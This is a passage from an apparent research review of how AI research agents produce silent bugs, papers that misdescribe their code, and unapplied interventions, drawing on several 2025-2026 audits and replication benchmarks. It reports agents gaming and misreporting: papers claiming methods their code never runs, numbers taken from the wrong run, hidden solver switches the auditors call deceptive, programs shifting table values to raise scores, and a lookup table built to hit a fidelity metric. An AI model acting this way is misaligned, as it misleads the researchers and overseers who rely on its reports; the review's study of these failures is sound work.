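| AI-Researcher | 12 of 15 | 9 of 12 |
| ScientistOne | 14 of 15 | 12 of 12 |

A reproducible score is weak evidence that the code is right, because faulty code usually gives the same faulty score when someone runs it again. Almost all of DeepScientist's scores could be reproduced, but two thirds of its papers described something other than the code that produced the scores. One AutoResearchClaw paper reported a score of 3,311, within 3% of the 3,214 that the code averaged when the auditors ran it. The paper attributes its score to a compact way of encoding conflicts between transactions, a quick approximation of their cost and an even spacing of the most contested ones, but the code does none of these things.

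People went through every failed score check, including those on the fifth task, and confirmed 22 errors. In 13 cases, the paper and the code measured the same thing but gave different values. Nine of these gaps were under 5%, small enough to come from random variation, but they consistently made the paper look better, which chance alone would not do. In four other cases, all from AI Scientist-v2, the model writing the paper had taken its score from a different stage of the search. One paper reported 25.39 for a solution that scored 22.79. Five of AutoResearchClaw's programs failed because they relied on helper files that were missing when the auditors ran them.

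### What the misalignments were

Meng and colleagues left out AI Scientist-v2 and sorted 95 separate discrepancies from 25 papers into three classes. A paper could fall into more than one class.

The largest class, with 49 findings in 19 papers, covers mechanisms that a paper describes but its code omits, implements only in part or replaces with a trivial fallback. One paper described a search from many starting points, but its code made a single pass. Another described a penalty meant to spread data over different network routes, but its code assigned all the data to the same route.

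In another 37 findings, across 15 papers, the code used a different kind of algorithm from the one the paper described. Typically, the paper said a language model or neural network guided the search, but the code followed a fixed set of rules. One paper reported an evolutionary search over 27 generations, but its code was a simple deterministic program. Less often, the paper proposed one method and rejected another, but the code used the rejected one.

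The auditors labelled the last nine findings, all from five AutoResearchClaw papers, deceptive. Some of the programs read a hidden setting and switched between several solvers, although the paper described a single algorithm. Others raised the score without solving the task. The label implies an intention that can't be proved from the code. For example, one hidden setting was called "ABLATION", and programmers routinely use such switches to run comparisons with a component removed.

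Some of these findings look like silent bugs, but others probably aren't. The route penalty is a good candidate, since it should have varied the routes but left them all the same. A language model that the code never calls is more likely to have been made up when the paper was written. The auditors traced the cause for AutoResearchClaw. One part of the system writes the code, and a later part writes the paper from information about the experiment. The later part doesn't see how the solver works, so it makes up names and methods to fit. The program may work exactly as planned, so the system's low figure is mainly evidence about how it writes papers.

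### How far to trust the ranking

The figures for AI Scientist-v2 are hard to interpret. Its developers built it for training machine learning models, so the auditors had to rewrite its goals and many of its prompts before it would attempt these tasks properly. They also added a step that submits the highest-scoring program, but the system wrote each paper from a program that a language model had selected. The two programs used different algorithms in all 15 runs, and the auditors did not have the papers rewritten. The submitted files also contained tuning and record-keeping code, which the judge compared with the paper as if it were part of the method.

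The result of 5 out of 15 therefore partly reflects the adaptation, and Meng and colleagues advise leaving this system out of comparisons on method and code. Without it, 26 of the remaining 60 papers (43%) failed. Meng and colleagues consider the system's score check valid, although that check also used the program chosen by their added step.

The auditors built ScientistOne, the system that did best in the audit. They designed it around the same standard the audit uses, and its Claim Verifier component checks drafts for unsupported statements. They also adapted the four competing systems themselves, and they acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results from them. This doesn't make the figures false, but ScientistOne's 14 out of 15 would be stronger evidence if an outside team had found it.

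The audit by Meng and colleagues counted a violation only when a majority of judges objected, so a faulty program could pass. In a task about arranging tables, programs from three systems, including the team's own ScientistOne, moved values between columns to raise their scores, and the official scoring program didn't detect this. Only AI-Researcher's program counted as a violation. One judge in five objected to ScientistOne's program, so the system's record of zero violations in 15 papers includes a program with a known exploit. The team reports this and says it did not estimate how many failures the audit missed.

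### Papers on open scientific problems

The benchmark by Lee and colleagues, published in October 2026, is larger and uses newer models. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to 15 papers in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics, and helped specify what an acceptable follow-up must contain. Nine agents attempted all 15, with no time limit and up to five rounds to review and improve their work.

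The grading included an integrity check, with conditions such as that the numbers in the paper appear in the logs and that the method matches the code. The agents knew these conditions in advance. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, graded every submission four times, and a condition counted as met only if at least three of the four gradings marked it as met. A submission failed the integrity check if it did not meet every condition.

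Of the 135 papers, 114 failed. The most common reason was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which the judge found in 90 papers. The numbers in 85 papers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 papers claimed work the agent had not completed. Only two presented hard-coded results as if the code had computed them.

| Agent (15 papers each) | Paper-code mismatch | Numbers contradict evidence | Failed integrity check |
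|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 12 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 13 | 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 14 | 14 | 15 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 13 | 13 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 | 14 | 15 |
| GLM 5.3 | 11 | 11 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 | 5 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | 3 | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 90 | 85 | 114 |

The all-or-nothing rule accounts for some of the failures. Each paper had about 18 integrity conditions, so an agent that met each one with 95% probability, independently of the others, would still fail on about 60% of its papers. When Lee and colleagues required only 90% of the conditions, Claude Opus 5.5 went from four passes to nine. The six agents with no passes still had none, so strict grading doesn't explain their failures.

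GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the agent with the best results. Lee and colleagues compared their grading with the scientists' opinions of anonymous papers, and the two agreed on every judgment about whether a paper had met its goal. But those papers came from Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the test couldn't show whether GPT-6 Astra grades its own work leniently. Lee and colleagues also asked the scientists about goals, weaknesses and scientific quality, but not specifically about whether the code matched the paper.

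*Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence by having Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the submissions with the same rubric. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 of them on integrity, compared with six for GPT-6 Astra. Both judges still found the fewest problems in the papers by OpenAI's agents, which failed 3.5% of the integrity conditions according to GPT-6 Astra and 1.3% according to Claude Opus 5.5.

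A competitor's model judged OpenAI's agents less harshly than OpenAI's own GPT-6 Astra did, so self-preference is unlikely to explain most of their lead. However, the sample included only eight papers by OpenAI's agents, which is too few to determine GPT-6 Astra's own place in the ranking. The pass rates clearly depend on the judge.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also reviewed all 540 original gradings to see what had gone wrong. Conditions requiring the paper to match the code failed 52% of the time, and conditions requiring a number to be traceable to the logs failed 38% of the time. Conditions aimed at open cheating, such as hard-coded values, failed about 1% of the time.

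Many of the mismatches are small. One paper claimed 400 rounds of training, but the logs showed 320. Another claimed ten random seeds when the agent had run nine. In a more serious case, a paper described a term in a physical model that the final simulation never applied.

Two of the paper's authors labelled 256 numbers from 18 submissions by hand to find out where unsupported numbers came from. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors, and 53 of the remaining 211 had no proper source. Of those 53, six did not appear in the agent's files, and the other 47 were real values that belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. Adjusted for how the sample was drawn, these misplaced values make up about 81% of the unsupported numbers. The two annotators labelled 48 of the numbers independently and agreed on 94% of them.

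One paper reported a fidelity of 0.9992 for its proposed method, but the logs recorded that value for the baseline. Another reported a single seed's result as the average of three. A third reported that a quantum circuit grew by a factor of 1.57, but the only matching value in the files was a timing of 1.57 seconds.

These look like reporting errors, but some may come from code. If a script fills in the results table and reads the baseline's entry instead of the new method's, it has a silent bug, even if the experiment ran perfectly. The labels record where a value came from but not how it got into the paper, so they don't show which errors came from code.

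Searching the files for a reported number misses most of these errors because the files do contain the number. In the labelled samples, a simple search accepted between 87% and 95% of the unsupported values. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore wrote a checker that also compares the words around the number in the paper with the words around each matching value in the files. It then repeats the comparison with ten slightly altered numbers, which for 0.4583 range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. The checker certifies the original number only if the wording matches well enough and none of the altered numbers matches as well.

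The check certified 85 numbers in the labelled samples, and 78 of them had the right source. It is designed to be cautious, and most of the numbers it left uncertified were traceable too, so a low certification rate doesn't mean that the rest are wrong. Across 99 submissions, it certified 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers, 63% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and between 8% and 17% of every other agent's. These rates support the two OpenAI agents' lead without relying on a language model as judge, though GPT-6 Astra's rate covers only four papers. The check certified only 14% of Claude Opus 5.5's numbers, although the official judge gave that agent good marks. The official judge examines a few headline numbers per paper, and Alfaqeeh and colleagues suspect that the agent gets those right and is less careful with the others.

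### Why these rates cannot be averaged

The teams counted different things, and a silent bug would affect each count differently. A simple average of the main failure rates, about 60%, therefore does not measure how often any one kind of failure occurs.

| Result | What counted as a failure | Would a silent bug count? |
|---|---|---|
| Beel and colleagues: 5 of 12 ideas | The code never ran | No, because code with a silent bug finishes |
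| Chen and colleagues: 8 of 10 tasks | Synthetic or placeholder results | Only if the agent forgot to replace a placeholder |
| Jansen and colleagues: 13 of 19 claimed discoveries | Unsound or not new | Yes, if someone found it |
| Meng and colleagues: 18 of 60 papers | The score didn't reproduce | Usually not, because the bug runs again too |
| Meng and colleagues: 26 of 60 papers | The paper described another algorithm | Only if it made the code that different |
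| Lee and colleagues: 90 of 135 papers | The paper and code disagreed | Only if the paper described the intended method |

The audits also covered different models. Beel and colleagues tested a system running on a 2024 model, while Lee and colleagues tested the leading agents of August 2026. The rate can also depend on what is counted, even within the same set of papers. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, 67% of the papers had a mismatch with their code, while 52% of the individual checks that paper and code matched failed.

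Counting only mismatches would not solve the problem, because a mismatch is not always a bug. The unused model term may be a coding mistake, or the agent may have deliberately dropped the term and then described the old plan. A paper can also mislead by omission, for instance by describing the model correctly without mentioning that the agent switched the term off for the final runs.

Code that matches its paper can also be wrong. Suppose an agent applies softmax twice, as in the earlier example, and then writes its method section by reading the code. It will report that the loss uses softmax outputs, and an auditor will find that the paper matches the code. A system can therefore improve its alignment score by describing its code more accurately, without making the code any more correct. The accurate description does let a careful reader spot the mistake in the paper.

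### What can be said about silent bugs themselves

None of these audits reports a rate for silent bugs, and their mismatch counts are consistent with a wide range of rates. In the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, 90 of the 135 papers were mismatched. If a tenth of those 90 contained a silent bug and the other 45 papers had none, the rate would be 7% (9 of 135). If a third of the 90 and a fifth of the 45 contained one, it would be 29% (39 of 135). The counts don't rule out a higher rate.

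In the audit by Meng and colleagues, the category closest to silent bugs is also the largest. It consists of mechanisms that were missing, incomplete or replaced by a trivial fallback, and it covers 19 of the 60 papers they classified from the four systems, or 32%. That figure is too high as a count of silent bugs, because the model that wrote the paper probably made up some of those mechanisms. But it also leaves out every bug that the paper described faithfully or the judge overlooked, so 32% is not a reliable minimum or maximum.

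The differences between agents are easier to interpret because Lee and colleagues tested all nine on the same tasks with the same judge. Claude Opus 4.8 had mismatches between paper and code in 15 papers, Claude Opus 5 in 12, and Claude Opus 5.5 in 5. Newer agents are evidently better at making their papers agree with their code, perhaps partly because they write fewer silent bugs. GPT-6 Astra had the best result so far, with no mismatches in 15 papers, but a sample this small is compatible with a true mismatch rate of up to about 22%.

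Measuring silent bugs directly would require a random sample of finished experiments, including dull ones. Each experiment would need a precise statement of what it was supposed to compute, written before the agent began coding. Someone would then have to test the code against that statement and record bugs separately from false descriptions.

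## Can coding agents faithfully implement a method that has already been published?

An agent's implementation of a published method is easier to check than a new experiment, whose correct result nobody knows in advance. The original researchers have usually released their code, or at least their results, so an evaluator can compare the agent's output with those.

Replication also isolates the step where silent bugs arise, because the agent only has to implement the method faithfully, not come up with a good idea or write a good paper. A faithful implementation is code that carries out the method as described, including its data, loss, procedure and metric. If the code runs but its output disagrees with the reference, the implementation probably differs from the original.

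The comparison still has two weaknesses. A model may have seen the published code during training and partly remember it. The reference code is also only one implementation, and it may not do exactly what the paper describes.

### Filling in a missing function

In several benchmarks from 2025, evaluators take a paper's public code, delete a function that implements part of the method, and ask a model to rewrite it from the paper. They then test the new function.

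ResearchCodeBench (2025) contains 212 tasks that involve implementing a published method, and the best model at the time solved 37.3% of them. Of the models' errors, 58.6% were in code that ran but did the wrong thing. If the best model's errors followed the same pattern, about 37% of its attempts would have run but been wrong, and only about half of its code that ran would have been correct.

*SciReplicate-Bench* (Xiang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can implement 100 functions from 36 papers on language processing. It removes all randomness and counts a solution as correct only if it passes all ten of the function's test cases. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 7% of the tasks from the description alone and 39% when it could also search the paper and the surrounding code and debug its work.

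Xiang and colleagues also measured whether the models understood the methods. Each model wrote a comment for every step of its code, and GPT-4o matched those comments to the steps of the original program. With all the tools, the models scored about 0.79 out of 1 on this measure, but only 23.5% of their solutions passed the tests. Another 24.9% had what the paper calls syntax errors, so roughly half seem to have run and returned a wrong output. A sensible comment is apparently weak evidence that the code is right.

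*From Reproduction to Replication* introduced the AutoExperiment benchmark, which varies how many functions are missing from a published paper's code. The tasks range from filling in a small part of the code to reimplementing all of it. The agent must also run the published paper's experiments, and the attempt fails if any result is wrong, even if the others match.

These scores come from models that are now old. But *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of developments up to June 2026, still lists code that runs but implements the wrong algorithm among the main problems of automated research.

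### What each way of scoring lets through

A replication score depends heavily on how the evaluators decide that code is correct.

| Scoring method | Silent bugs that can pass |
|---|---|
| Unit tests on one function | Bugs that affect only untested inputs; mistakes in how the rest of the program uses the function |
| Numerical tolerance on the final result | Bugs smaller than the tolerance; errors that cancel; shortcuts that reach the same score |
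| A rubric of many small requirements | A wrong line in a component that otherwise looks complete |
| A person or model reading the code | Plausible code that gives the wrong output |

Running more unit tests on a function makes it less likely that a bug will go unnoticed. Suppose a function fails on one input in five, such as texts with padding. Three randomly chosen tests would all miss the bug 51% of the time (0.8³), and ten would all miss it 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). *SciReplicate-Bench* has ten tests per function. *LMR-BENCH* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025), a similar benchmark of 28 functions, has about three.

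An evaluator's tolerance can be wider than the improvement a method produces. Suppose a paper reports 83.2% accuracy for a baseline and 84.0% for its new method, and an evaluator accepts any score within 2% of the published one (82.3% to 85.7%). An agent whose code never applies the method gets 83.2% and passes. Checking the gain over the baseline would reveal the problem, because it should be 0.8 points and is zero.

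Rubrics give partial credit, which a language model usually assigns. PaperBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, asks agents to replicate 20 machine learning papers from scratch. The blog post *Paper Replication with Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the best agent originally scored 21.0%, compared with 41.4% for human experts. With partial credit, an agent can score 21% without replicating a fifth of the papers. It might lose only one rubric item for a reversed sign that ruins every result in the replication.

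Newer rubric graders may be more consistent. Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) built Replica, a replication benchmark whose automatically generated rubrics give low-noise scores that agree with human assessments. This agreement on overall quality is reassuring, but people and models can both miss the same faulty line.

Yan and colleagues scored the same code in three ways. Of the 28 functions that GPT-4.1 wrote without agent tools, 12 passed the unit tests. A language-model judge that compared the code with the original rated only two completely correct, and human readers accepted nine. The judge often rejected working code that differed from the original. The human readers were more willing to accept such differences, but they sometimes approved unfamiliar code that looked plausible and gave the wrong output.

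### A perfect score on whole papers

By mid-2026, agents could get much further with entire papers. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent turn each claim in a paper into a target and record evidence for it. A run counted as complete only if the evidence was in its files, regardless of what the agent wrote in its final message. The agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs on four papers, according to the summary *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*.

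This is not an updated PaperBench score, because the papers and the scoring are different. Repeated runs also split the same paper into different targets and varied in how closely they matched the published numbers. A target is easier to meet when the agent words it loosely, such as "the new method has a lower error", than when it specifies an error to three decimal places.

### Writing the requirements down first

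*Beyond Execution* (Yu, Xu et al., 2026) describes ABE-Ralph, a system designed to keep agents faithful to a published method by setting the requirements before coding begins. It gives the agent a contract, a structured file that lists the original paper's claims, datasets, baselines, metrics and any essential components. The system also restricts what the agent may change when something goes wrong. For example, if the program runs out of memory, the agent may process fewer images at a time, but it may not shrink them from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64.

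One contract covers Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a method of finding text that answers a question. The agent has to show that DPR beats an established keyword search on two datasets. The contract gives an expected range for each score and a budget of 18 hours on a laptop's graphics processor, and it explicitly allows a smaller experiment than the original. GPT-4.1, a language model, generated the contract, so it could contain mistakes.

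Yu and colleagues ran the system on 30 well-known methods and found problems in 17 runs. They sorted the problems into five failure modes, and a run could have several.

| Failure mode | Runs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete execution | 16 | No results for an object detector on one of its main datasets |
| Silent protocol degradation | 6 | Training a search model without the difficult examples it relies on |
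| Method integrity collapse | 5 | Fine-tuning the language model BERT on tasks the agent chose itself |
| Scale-driven conclusion inversion | 4 | A reduced version of an image model beating the full one on little data |
| Quantitative key mismatch | 2 | Storing a score under "acc" when the checker expected "accuracy" |

The headline figure of 17 mixes serious and minor problems. In four runs, the only problem was that the work was incomplete, and a fifth was incomplete and had a naming problem. For the other 12, the appendix describes a problem with the method, the protocol or the conclusion.

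The run on PEGASUS, a model that summarises text, shows how an unfaithful implementation can make a good method look bad. The agent was supposed to start from a pretrained model, but the download failed, so it trained one from random weights for three passes over 50,000 examples. This version of PEGASUS scored 32% below BERT and 55% below BART, although the original paper had reported that PEGASUS performed best.

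Conclusion inversion can happen even when the code is entirely faithful. Some methods beat simpler ones only with a lot of data or computing power, so a small experiment can correctly measure a disadvantage that would disappear at the original scale.

### How strong is the evidence for the contracts?

ABE-Ralph checks each run at three levels. In the main text, these are demanding. The first level requires the method to beat its baseline if it did so in the original paper, and its score to be close to the published one:

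|m − m*| / |m*| ≤ ε

Here m is the new score, m* is the published score and ε is the tolerance. The second level compares the paper's claims with the code's logic and the logs. The third compares the structure of the agent's program with that of the original algorithm.

The pseudocode in the appendix describes much weaker checks. The first level only checks whether the expected dataset and method names appear in the results file, and the result doesn't affect the final decision. At the second level, Claude reads the paper's claims and the agent's report, but not the code. The third level searches the main program for the names of required components. The DPR contract lists none, so this check would have nothing to search for. DPR is one of the 13 runs that Yu and colleagues classify as clean.

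The failure labels are also unreliable. A program assigns them by searching for phrases such as "from scratch", or "baseline" followed by "outperform". An accurate report that a baseline won could trigger the label for an inverted conclusion.

The main text and the appendix also conflict on some cases. In one run, the agent was supposed to combine a text generator with a search system. According to the main text, the agent replaced the generator with a simple string lookup, but the appendix describes a generator that answered from memory when the search failed. The main text also uses the DPR run as its example of a naming mismatch, although that run is described as clean in the appendix.

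Yu and colleagues tested how much each level contributed by deleting its instructions from the agent's prompts, one level at a time. The average score was 44.2 with every level in place, and it fell by 5.5 points without the second level, 1.6 without the third and 0.7 without the first. The experiment measures how the instructions affected the agent's work, but doesn't show how many bugs each check caught.

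The individual cases are still useful examples of how a replication can go wrong. They also suggest that a written contract is not enough, since the agents had one in all 17 runs with problems. The evidence does not show how many unfaithful implementations ABE-Ralph misses or how many of its warnings are false. Someone would have to read the code of all 30 runs independently to find out.

### A lookup table with 100% fidelity

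Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *ReproBAIT*, tested whether agents could rebuild biological AI tools. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from AI, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. They gave each agent the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor and either the abstract or the full text of the paper. The agents had no internet access and could design the tool however they liked. The researchers defined fidelity as

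fidelity = 100% × (score of the agent's tool / score of the released tool)

This measures whether the new tool performs as well as the original on one metric, not whether the agent implemented the published method.

Scores were high for two of the three tools. Given the full paper, Claude Opus 5 averaged 109.5% fidelity on ProteinMPNN, which proposes an amino acid sequence for a protein of a given shape, and the other three agents averaged between 77% and 92%. On a closed-source tool for designing molecules, every agent averaged between 99% and 102%. Muthupandiyan and colleagues attribute the scores above 100% to agents optimising the chosen metric, and do not regard those versions of the tools as better overall.

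The third tool, RFdiffusion3, generates new protein shapes. The metric was the share of shapes that were designable, meaning that software could find a sequence predicted to fold into nearly the same shape. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged about 100% fidelity, but it had built a lookup table of known proteins instead of training a generator. Between 86% and 98% of its shapes were almost identical to entries in a public database.

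Claude Opus 5 reached 57.9% and 60.0% in its two best attempts without a lookup table. But at least 99 of the 100 shapes in each attempt contained no beta sheets, a common protein structure, while 98 of 100 shapes from the released tool did contain them. The agent's shapes may have been easier to fold, so the metric could have overstated its success.

The researchers also ran the original training code for 12 hours on the same hardware. ProteinMPNN reached 89% of its published performance, but RFdiffusion3 scored zero. The researchers had not adapted RFdiffusion3's settings to a short run, and the released version had trained for much longer. An exact copy of the published RFdiffusion3 code would therefore have scored 0% under these conditions, far below the roughly 100% that a lookup table scored.

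Kimi K3 scored 0% on RFdiffusion3 in all six attempts, but the original code also scored 0% in this control run. Kimi K3's failures could therefore be due to either a bug or insufficient training.

The agents may have implemented ProteinMPNN partly from memory, since it is the oldest of the three tools and has many public copies. A language model searched the records of all 72 attempts for details that the agents could not have got from the materials provided. It flagged 24 attempts, 17 of them on ProteinMPNN. Most of the flags were only suggestive, and the model may have made mistakes.

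### Social science without the original code

*Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 48 papers in economics and political science. Human replicators had already confirmed that the original code reproduced the published results. A language model extracted a description of the methods from each paper, without the results, and made blank copies of the tables. The agents then wrote new code to fill in the tables from the original data, without seeing the paper or its code.

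Most of the published numbers in these tables were regression coefficients, standard errors and sample sizes. A regression coefficient estimates how much one quantity changes with another. In the best system, GPT-5.4 in a coding program called OpenCode, 91% of the coefficients had the same sign as the original, and more than 80% fell within the original 95% confidence interval. Always guessing "positive" would have given the right sign 68% of the time. The weakest systems got 78% of the signs right and just over half of the coefficients within the interval.

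Checking whether a result falls within the published confidence interval can be a lenient test. If the published coefficient is 0.10 with a standard error of 0.04, the interval runs from about 0.02 to 0.18. An estimate of 0.03 would count as a match, although it is less than a third of the original. Under a stricter test, which required the numbers in a table to be within 2% of the originals on average, the best systems reproduced only a little over a fifth of the tables.

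These percentages also leave out coefficients that an agent failed to produce, which made up 15% to 24% of the total, depending on the system. However, many of the largest errors were differences in units. An agent might report cents where the paper used dollars, and the scoring program counted that as wrong.

Results also varied when Kohler and colleagues reran two of the systems on 20 papers. The overall grades of most tables barely changed, but about half of the individual coefficients differed significantly between runs. A single successful replication is therefore weak evidence that the same agent would get the same number again.

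Agents have an easier task when they receive the original code. Alizadeh et al. describe agents in that setting as increasingly reliable at carrying out computations, but also found that subtle changes to the prompt could push them to search for an analysis that confirmed the expected result.

### How much of this is the paper's fault?

Papers leave out details, so some code that looks unfaithful may be a reasonable reading of an incomplete description. Kohler and colleagues used an agent running GPT-5.4 to look for the cause of each discrepancy in the tables with poor scores. The agent located the difference between the original code and the new code, then traced it back through the methods description to the paper.

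It traced more than three quarters of the discrepancies to a specific source. The largest group came from papers that omitted or misdescribed something their code did. The agents' mistakes were the second largest group, though a fairly small share for the strongest systems. Other discrepancies came from missing data or errors in extracting the methods.

One paper didn't explain how its dataset recorded political parties. Claude Code assumed that 100 meant Democrat, but the dataset used 200. The guess was reasonable, since 100 means Democrat in Voteview, a widely used database of votes in the US Congress. GPT-5.4 in OpenCode guessed 200 and got a better score.

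An omission like this explains the wrong guess, but code that was supposed to identify Democrats still identified other people. For anyone relying on the result, this is a silent bug even if the paper is mostly to blame. The agent could have reduced the harm by stating its assumption next to the result.

The number of discrepancies blamed on papers also depends on the agent. All the systems worked from the same descriptions, but the stronger ones more often filled the gaps correctly. GPT-5.4 assigned the blame and also powered three of the seven systems tested, so it may have judged code that resembled its own too leniently.

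Xiang and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They compared every task's description with the original code, listed what was missing or different, and gave the list to three models.

| Model | Solved before | Solved with the missing details | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22% | 47% | 32% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 22% | 6% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | 18% | 22% | 5% |

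The last column divides the improvement by the original failure rate. For DeepSeek-V3, incomplete descriptions account for up to about a third of the failures. The extra details made little difference for the other two models, perhaps because they couldn't use them well. These figures may overstate the effect of omissions, because a list of details drawn from the original code can reveal part of the solution.

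The two studies are compatible. The models that Xiang and colleagues tested in 2025 made many mistakes of their own, so better descriptions could help only so much. Stronger agents make fewer mistakes, so gaps in the papers account for a larger share of the remaining problems. The studies also cover different fields, and a social science result can depend on many small decisions about data cleaning.

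Sometimes the reference is wrong. If a paper's code differs from the procedure described in the paper, an agent that follows the paper will fail the test. Xiang and colleagues found that such contradictions were much rarer than omissions. Experts who audited SciCode, a benchmark of scientific programming problems, also found faulty reference answers, so a correct solution can be marked wrong and one that repeats the mistake can pass.

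Neither explanation accounts for the clearest failures. The BERT paper names the tasks to test the model on, but the agent in ABE-Ralph chose others. GPT-5.6 Sol had the full RFdiffusion3 paper in three of its six attempts, and it built a lookup table every time.

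## How can an experiment finish without its intervention being applied?

If a new method scores the same as its baseline, the intervention may have had no effect, or it may never have been applied. An intervention is unapplied when the code names or configures it but it never alters the computation. The experiment then compares the baseline with itself, although the log, file names and eventual paper all use the intervention's name.

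### From a setting to a changed output

Suppose an agent wants to steer a language model by adding a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next. It writes a strength of 4.0 in a configuration file. A script has to read that number and pass it to the function that installs the edit. The function has to add the vector to the right activations while the model runs, and the altered activations have to influence the output. The chain can break at any of these points without an error message. Sometimes a mismatched name is enough:

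```python
# invented; the configuration file contains "steer_strength: 4.0"
strength = cfg.get("steering_strength", 0.0)   # no such name, so the code uses 0.0
run_name = f"steer_{cfg['steer_strength']}"    # the log still shows 4.0
```

The configuration file is correct, so rereading it won't reveal the problem. The agent would have to print the strength at the point where the code uses it.

A loop can also attach the right label to the wrong value. This is probably why the AI Scientist's parameter, mentioned earlier, stayed at 2. Beel and colleagues had asked the system to test e-fold cross-validation. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation splits the data into k parts and trains k times, each time testing on a different part. The e-fold version adjusts the number of parts, e, to save energy, and the system meant to compare e = 2, 3, 4 and 5. The faulty line may have looked like this:

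```python
# invented reconstruction
for e in [2, 3, 4, 5]:
    results[e] = cross_validate(model, data, folds=2)   # wrong: should be folds=e
```

This code would fill four rows of a results table with measurements of e = 2. The rows would be identical if the seed were fixed, but otherwise random differences between them could look like a trend.

The AI Scientist also failed to rerun the k-fold baseline, and e-fold appeared to perform better. Beel and colleagues call that outcome impossible, because e-fold can save energy but by design can't outperform k-fold. The experiment had produced a positive finding without ever varying its main setting. The system added 818 characters to the program in its first round of editing, and the program's length didn't change in the other four rounds.

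### Code that never runs

Even when a setting is correct, the program may never reach the code that uses it. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) describes a system of tools that helps agents play ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. One version added a way to restart a game after winning it and replay a better solution. But an earlier line blocked every action once the agent had won, so the restart code never ran and three games stayed at their old scores. After Wu fixed the order, two of them improved in test runs, one from 84 to 100 and the other from 92 to 100.

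The average score had already risen from 94.0 to 96.5 in the version where the restart code never ran, because that version contained other changes. Anyone who judged the restart feature by the score would have concluded that it helped.

People make the same mistake when they adapt someone else's system. Meng and colleagues registered a function to evaluate each solution from AI Scientist-v2, but the system ran its generated code another way and never called the function.

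Environment variables, which are settings stored outside the program, add another way to run the wrong version. The hidden settings in AutoResearchClaw's programs, for example, were environment variables that the programs read as they loaded. If a script sets the variable after loading the program, the choice has already been made:

```python
# invented
import solver                          # reads ABLATION now and picks the full method
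os.environ["ABLATION"] = "no_penalty"  # too late to change the choice
solver.run()
```

The log would list a run without the penalty, but the penalty would still be applied. In another program from the audit, a variable switched off a loop that tuned the solver's settings. The same file scored 26.26 with the loop and 22.34 without it.

An ablation, which removes a component to see what it contributes, is especially easy to leave unapplied because the program still works with the component in place. The final method in one AutoResearchClaw paper was "GRASP Without Symbiosis", but the submitted code created a SymbioticGRASPPacker, the version with symbiosis. The agent may have failed to switch the component off, or two working versions may have been mixed up at the writing stage. Either way, the submitted code can't support a claim about the method without symbiosis.

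### Edits that miss the model

Researchers often alter activations with a hook, a function that PyTorch runs whenever a chosen module does its computation. Some code uses a module's weights without running the module itself. PyTorch's own multi-head attention module passes the weights of its output layer straight to a lower-level function, so a hook on that layer never runs. A hook can also run and change nothing:

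```python
# invented
def steer(module, inputs, output):
    output = output + 4.0 * direction   # builds a new tensor

# wrong: "return output" is missing
```

PyTorch keeps the original output unless the hook returns a replacement or overwrites the numbers in place, so counting how often the hook ran doesn't show whether it changed anything. In the experiments of *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026), the hook runs at every step while the model writes up to 4,096 tokens, but it deliberately changes the output only at the step that processes the prompt, so a counter could show thousands of calls for a single edit.

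Adapters fail in a similar way. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a model's behaviour without altering the original weights. In LoRA, the most common kind, a layer with weights W computes

output = Wx + BAx

where A and B are small matrices and B starts at zero. A new adapter therefore has no effect until someone trains it. If the evaluation script creates an adapter when it should load the trained one, it tests the original model under the new model's name.

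Downloaded adapters can be just as ineffective. *Audit Before You Merge* (2026) searched the Hugging Face Hub for adapters to several base models and checked a random 40 for each model family. Of those that loaded, 18% had weights close to zero, so they would have changed almost nothing. Another 66% were made for a different base model from the one the search specified. Many of these would work on their own base model, so the 66% measures how often someone who trusts the search results would attach the wrong adapter, not how often adapters are faulty.

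Training can also leave out part of what it was supposed to change. The optimizer, which updates the weights, only handles the parameters on its list:

```python
# invented
optimizer = Adam(model.parameters())
model.head = NewHead()                 # wrong order: the optimizer never updates it
```

A documented case comes from *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which compared ways of training a model to recognise unsafe prompts. One configuration added several new layers but listed only the last of them for training, so the others kept their initial values. The last layer could still learn from the outputs of the untrained ones. The team found the omission after the runs and repeated the experiment with all the new layers trained and nothing else changed.

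Code can also train weights and then fail to save them. *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing* (2026) describes published code that trained both a LoRA adapter and the base model's weights, then saved only the adapter. Anyone who loaded the saved adapter would have tested a different model from the one training produced.

### Changes that never reach the prompt

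Many experiments on language models change only the text the model reads. The change can get lost when a program assembles that text from several templates. The prompt-safety study was meant to vary the wrapper text around each prompt, but its scoring program put every variant inside the original wrapper again, so the test didn't vary the wrapper as planned. The team stopped reporting those results as a test of the wrapper.

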